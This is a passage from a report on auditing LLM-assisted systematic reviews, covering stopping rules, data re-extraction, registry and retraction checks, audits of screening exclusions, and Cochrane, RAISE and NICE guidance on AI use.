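Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose instead to stop screening once the answer seems settled, whatever the recall. They tried this on 135 outcomes from reviews of diagnostic tests, where the question was whether a test was accurate enough to be useful. Their better rule stops when the confidence interval lies entirely on one side of a chosen threshold. Decisions made under this rule matched those based on the full evidence for 97% of outcomes on false positives, using 31% of the relevant studies, and for 93% on sensitivity, using 42%.

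The rule would be dangerous in the five-trial example, despite the attractive saving. If trial A ranked first, the review would stop after that trial and report a benefit of 4 points, because the trial's interval of 0.08 to 7.92 excludes zero. Checking the interval after every new study also makes it more likely that the interval will exclude zero by chance at some point.

Results for stopping rules also vary a lot between tests. A method called SCAL found 98% of the relevant studies in Fletcher and Stevenson's test, but Repke and colleagues' version found only 26%, although both tests drew on some of the same collections of reviews. A rule that worked in a published test may therefore fail in a team's own software. Of the major screening platforms that Repke and colleagues considered, only NACSOS had a built-in statistical stopping rule.

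### Checking the extracted numbers

For data extraction, the most useful audit is a blind re-extraction of the numbers that enter the meta-analysis. The five-trial example uses only 30 numbers: the mean, standard deviation (SD) and number of patients for each arm of each trial. Re-extracting them would take about 25 minutes at the speed of the people who worked without AI in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, plus any extra time to find the right tables. This check can catch omissions, wrong time points and reversed directions, but not a number that is wrong in the paper itself.

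In a review with thousands of numbers, the team may have to choose which ones to re-extract. Numbers from the trials with the most weight are the obvious choice. A 1-point error in the result of trial B or D moves the pooled estimate by 0.36 points, while the same error in trial A, C or E moves it by 0.09.

However, auditors who check trials in order of weight can miss an extraction error that lowers a trial's weight. For example, if the LLM mistakes trial D's SD of 10 for a standard error, the software converts it into an SD of 141, and D's weight falls from 1 to 0.005. The pooled estimate becomes 1.57 (0.09 to 3.05), the same false benefit as if the review had omitted trial D, and the auditors would check D last. It is safer to start with the trials that have the most patients, then add any small trial with a surprisingly large weight.

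Range and unit checks would catch this error. Software compares each number with the range of possible values and with the corresponding numbers in other trials. An SD of 141 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, and it stands out beside four SDs of 10. The software can also check that a trial did not analyse more patients than it randomised, and that each estimate lies inside its own confidence interval. These checks take almost no effort, but they can't catch a plausible number taken from the wrong place, such as trial B's four-week result.

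A leave-one-out analysis, which repeats the meta-analysis without each trial in turn, takes seconds and can help find that error. With the four-week result in the table, the pooled estimate is 1.73 (0.55 to 2.91). The estimate still shows a benefit without any one of trials A, C, D or E, but without B it falls to 1.00 (-0.48 to 2.48), and the interval includes zero. The review's conclusion therefore depends on trial B, so the team can reread that paper first.

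Leave-one-out analysis can't show whether the influential number is wrong. In the correct table, removing trial D also changes the conclusion, although D's numbers are right. The analysis also misses errors that affect several entries, such as the apparent double counting of experiments in *AutoSynthesis*.

To state an error rate, the team needs to check a random sample of all the extracted numbers, because the ones that most affect the results may not be typical. If the team checks 99 numbers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the extracted numbers are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, it would have to check 299 and find no errors.

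### Checks against registries and databases

A review can pass all of these checks and still rest on incomplete or false evidence. Detecting this requires information from outside the papers.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry matching | Searches registries for eligible trials and compares planned outcomes with published ones | Unpublished trials, dropped or switched outcomes | Unregistered trials | A second, smaller search and a comparison for each trial |
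| Trustworthiness assessment | Applies a tool such as INSPECT-SR to each trial | Impossible results, reused tables, late registration | A careful fabrication | About 45 minutes per trial for each of two assessors |
| Reference lookup | Compares each reference with its database record | Invented papers, wrong identifiers | A real paper that doesn't support the claim | Seconds per reference, plus time to examine mismatches |
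| Retraction alerts | Has software check the included studies regularly, before and after release | Trials that a journal has retracted | Bad trials that no journal has retracted | Very little for the software, more for updating the review |

An auditor has to match trials to registrations in both directions. The auditor looks up the registration of each trial in the review and checks for registered outcomes that the trial's paper left out, then searches the registry for completed trials that the review lacks. Only the second search could reveal trial F, the unpublished trial in which patients on the treatment did worse. If the company had posted no results, the review could at least report that 400 patients' data were missing.

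A retraction check on the day of publication isn't enough, because most of the affected reviews in the VITALITY study came out before the retractions. An alert about later retractions would let the team remove the retracted trial and rerun the analysis. If a journal retracted the invented trial G, the review would no longer show a clear benefit. The software could update the analysis within a day, but someone would still have to publish the correction and tell the guideline panels that had used the review.

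Reference lookup is the best tested of these checks, because Topaz and colleagues used it on 2.5 million papers. The others are less proven in AI-made reviews. Ren and colleagues did not test whether LLMs can spot a switched outcome, and the INSPECT-AI pilot did not measure accuracy. Automatic reanalysis after a retraction has been proposed but has no published test in AI-made reviews.

### A source record for every number

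An auditor can work much faster if the pipeline records where each number came from. Here is what such a record might look like for the wrong number from trial B:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 3 |
| Used in the review as | Difference in symptom score at 12 weeks |
| Document | Trial B's main paper, journal version |
| Location | Results table, row "Symptom score", column "Week 4" |
| Patients | Everyone randomised |
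| Calculation | None |
| Extracted by | Name and version of the model, prompt, date |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |

The second and fourth rows contradict each other, so an auditor can see the mistake before opening the paper. The record also needs checking, because an LLM could write "Week 12" in the location field by mistake. Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, but a person may have to decide whether it supports the number.

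Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed datasets about security flaws in software in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*. They coded 111 papers in detail and required a word-for-word quotation from the paper for every positive rating, which gave them 729 quotations. Because a quotation can't prove that something is absent, they searched the full text for a feature before recording that a paper lacked it. Medical reviewers could run the same kind of search whenever an LLM writes "not reported".

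A source record shows whether a number came from the trial's own report or from someone else's review, and makes it easier to trace every result that relied on a retracted paper. It can't reveal a missing study or false data, or guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. Nong and colleagues used an LLM to help screen records, and they acknowledge that readers can inspect the screening decisions but can't rerun the screening.

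An automated pipeline can easily save most of this information, which people would find tedious to write down. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, advise reviewers to check that an LLM tool records its model version and prompts. They also suggest rejecting a tool if there is no way to monitor or audit its output.

### What auditors found in AI-screened reviews

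Several teams that used LLMs to screen records have published checks of the exclusions, including Nong and colleagues in their security review. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews ways for software to judge whether a program's output is correct. Wang's *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) maps papers that introduce tests for LLMs. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) covers the effect of waste heat on city climates. The table also includes the check by Zabaleta and Lin described earlier.

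| Review | Excluded records | Records checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 591 | 122 | 7 eligible |
| *LLM-Based Test Oracles* | 2,067 | 207 | 1 eligible |
| Wang | 131,525 | 50 | None eligible |
| *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* | 2,343 | 150 | 9 needed another look, which led to 12 more papers |
| Zabaleta and Lin | 36,816 | 500 | 2 eligible |

Wang's audit provides the weakest evidence, even though its result looks the best. It found no eligible records in a sample of 50, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, the pile of 131,525 would contain about 7,600 missed papers, compared with the 14,767 that Wang included. Wang also checked 100 of the included papers and confirmed 99, but this measures precision and can't detect missed papers.

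The audit in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* is the most informative because it shows how possible errors could affect the review's conclusions. It found one error in 207 records, which implies about nine missed records among the 1,860 that nobody checked (95% confidence interval about 0 to 50). Roughly half of the records that reached full-text reading qualified, so nine missed records would mean about four missed studies. The review found that 42 of 83 studies, a narrow majority, used methods that need no formal specification of what the program should do. If all four missed studies used methods that do need one, the majority would become a minority (42 of 87), as the review discloses. With 50 missed records, the upper limit, the effect could be several times larger.

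In the urban climate review, the team reran the same LLM on 2,497 rejected records and recovered 25 papers. The team then sampled 90 of the remaining high-confidence rejections and 60 of the medium-confidence ones. Nine of the 60 needed further review, and another search of the rejected records added 12 papers. Together, the two steps supplied 37 of the 580 papers in the provisional collection, or 6%. The team accepted the other high-confidence rejections without further review, though even a sample of 90 with no errors can't rule out an error rate of 3%.

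Figalová and colleagues also did an extra run later, using GPT-5.4. It kept 13 records that all four of the original screening methods had dropped. Eleven were clearly off topic, but the other two should have gone on to full-text reading.

These audits show that sampling is practical and finds missed papers. They don't show how often an audit would correct a medical meta-analysis, because most of the reviews are about computing or climate and none of the audits measured a change in a pooled estimate. The audits also cover only retrieved records. Nong and colleagues estimate their recall at 98.6%, but they note that this excludes anything their search didn't find.

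Evidence from audits of the later stages is more limited. Neither the human check of otto-SR's data nor the audit of PARIS's working files tested a full set of checks from search to publication, so nobody knows what share of silent errors such a set would catch.

### What Cochrane, RAISE and NICE require

The main guidance for reviewers comes from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers by more than 30 authors from different review organisations. The first paper gives general recommendations, the second covers building and testing AI tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. The November 2025 position statement from Cochrane and its partners builds on RAISE. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, a webinar from October 2026, still presents both as the current expectations. NICE, the UK's guideline body, has its own policy for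 companies and academic groups that send it evidence.

| Guidance | Oversight and disclosure | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position statement, November 2025 | Both required | Not required within the review, though authors must justify the tool with evidence |
| RAISE guidance published by Cochrane, March 2026 | Both required | Required for tasks that need validation within the review, with no pass mark |
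| NICE position statement, August 2024 | Both required | Submitters should validate AI methods and present the results, with no pass mark |

Under the joint position statement, review authors should decide, while writing the protocol, how much error is acceptable given who will use the review. They must report the tool's version and date of use, why they trust it, how they checked its output and what its limitations are. They should also share prompts, outputs and code where practical. But they can base their justification on published evaluations, or on another team's properly justified use of the same tool in a similar review, so a single early test could end up justifying the tool's use in a series of reviews.

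The March 2026 guidance is stricter. It sorts uses of AI into five groups, which Cochrane lists as acceptable, needing human verification, needing validation within the review, exploratory only, and not acceptable. Verification typically means a person reads the entire output and corrects it. Validation means the team measures the tool's performance in its own review, for example by comparing it with people, and judges whether it is good enough. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* puts drafting text and translating search queries in the verification group, and any use of AI for screening, data extraction or quality assessment in the validation group.

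In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng describes the rule for LLMs more loosely, as either verification or validation. Both are realistic for data extraction. For screening, verifying all the output would mean reading every excluded record, so a team that wants to save time has to measure the error rate instead.

The guidance doesn't give a pass mark because the field has not agreed on one. Flemyng (2025) surveyed 92 people for *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. They typically expected AI-assisted work to reach 85% to 92.5% recall in screening and 95% accuracy in data extraction, though some were confused about what recall and precision meant. CESAR has limits for dropping a tool, but its minimum sensitivity for data extraction rose from 90% in Gartlehner's April slides to 92% in Flemyng's June article.

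A pass mark would also be hard to enforce in a single review. A team with 20 included studies would have to read 63% of the excluded records to show 90% recall, which would take up most of the time the tool saved. It would make more sense to measure a tool's recall across many reviews, as CESAR is trying to do, and ask each team to check a smaller sample for serious errors. Flemyng told The New Republic that the evidence doesn't yet support a "blanket roll-out" of any of these tools.

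NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) allows AI only where it adds demonstrable value and says it should support people, not replace them. It asks submitters to declare and explain any use of AI, and gives technical and external validation as an example of keeping a capable person involved. Sonabend-Friend's slides, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (February 2026), list this statement as current guidance. They also describe a possible future in which NICE trusts AI agents to complete a whole literature review without human intervention. That would require a different policy and much better evidence.

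In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Consideration of Automation or Augmentation*, NICE researchers McFarlane, Casey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 studies of LLM tools. They concluded that AI-assisted screening of titles and abstracts had consistently high sensitivity, but that full-text screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment were inconsistent and needed closer oversight. The conclusion about abstracts is hard to reconcile with the tests by Huotala and colleagues, in which newer models wrongly excluded more than half of the relevant papers. A team should therefore check the exclusions in its own review, even when screening titles and abstracts.

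Many reviews don't meet even the easier requirement of disclosure. Scotti and colleagues found 96 reviews, all from publishers with high standards, in which software had excluded records that nobody read. Of these, 57 did not report the stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations of excluding records this way.

Olewinska, Benayed and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines*, found a similar gap. All 29 NICE guidelines they examined had used EPPI-Reviewer, software with optional AI features, but 21 did not report whether anyone had switched these on. Published appraisals of drugs and other technologies that had used AI gave little information about validation or performance. Three appraisals still in progress reported much more, including human verification, comparisons with human reviewers and performance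 figures, but three are too few to show that reporting is improving.
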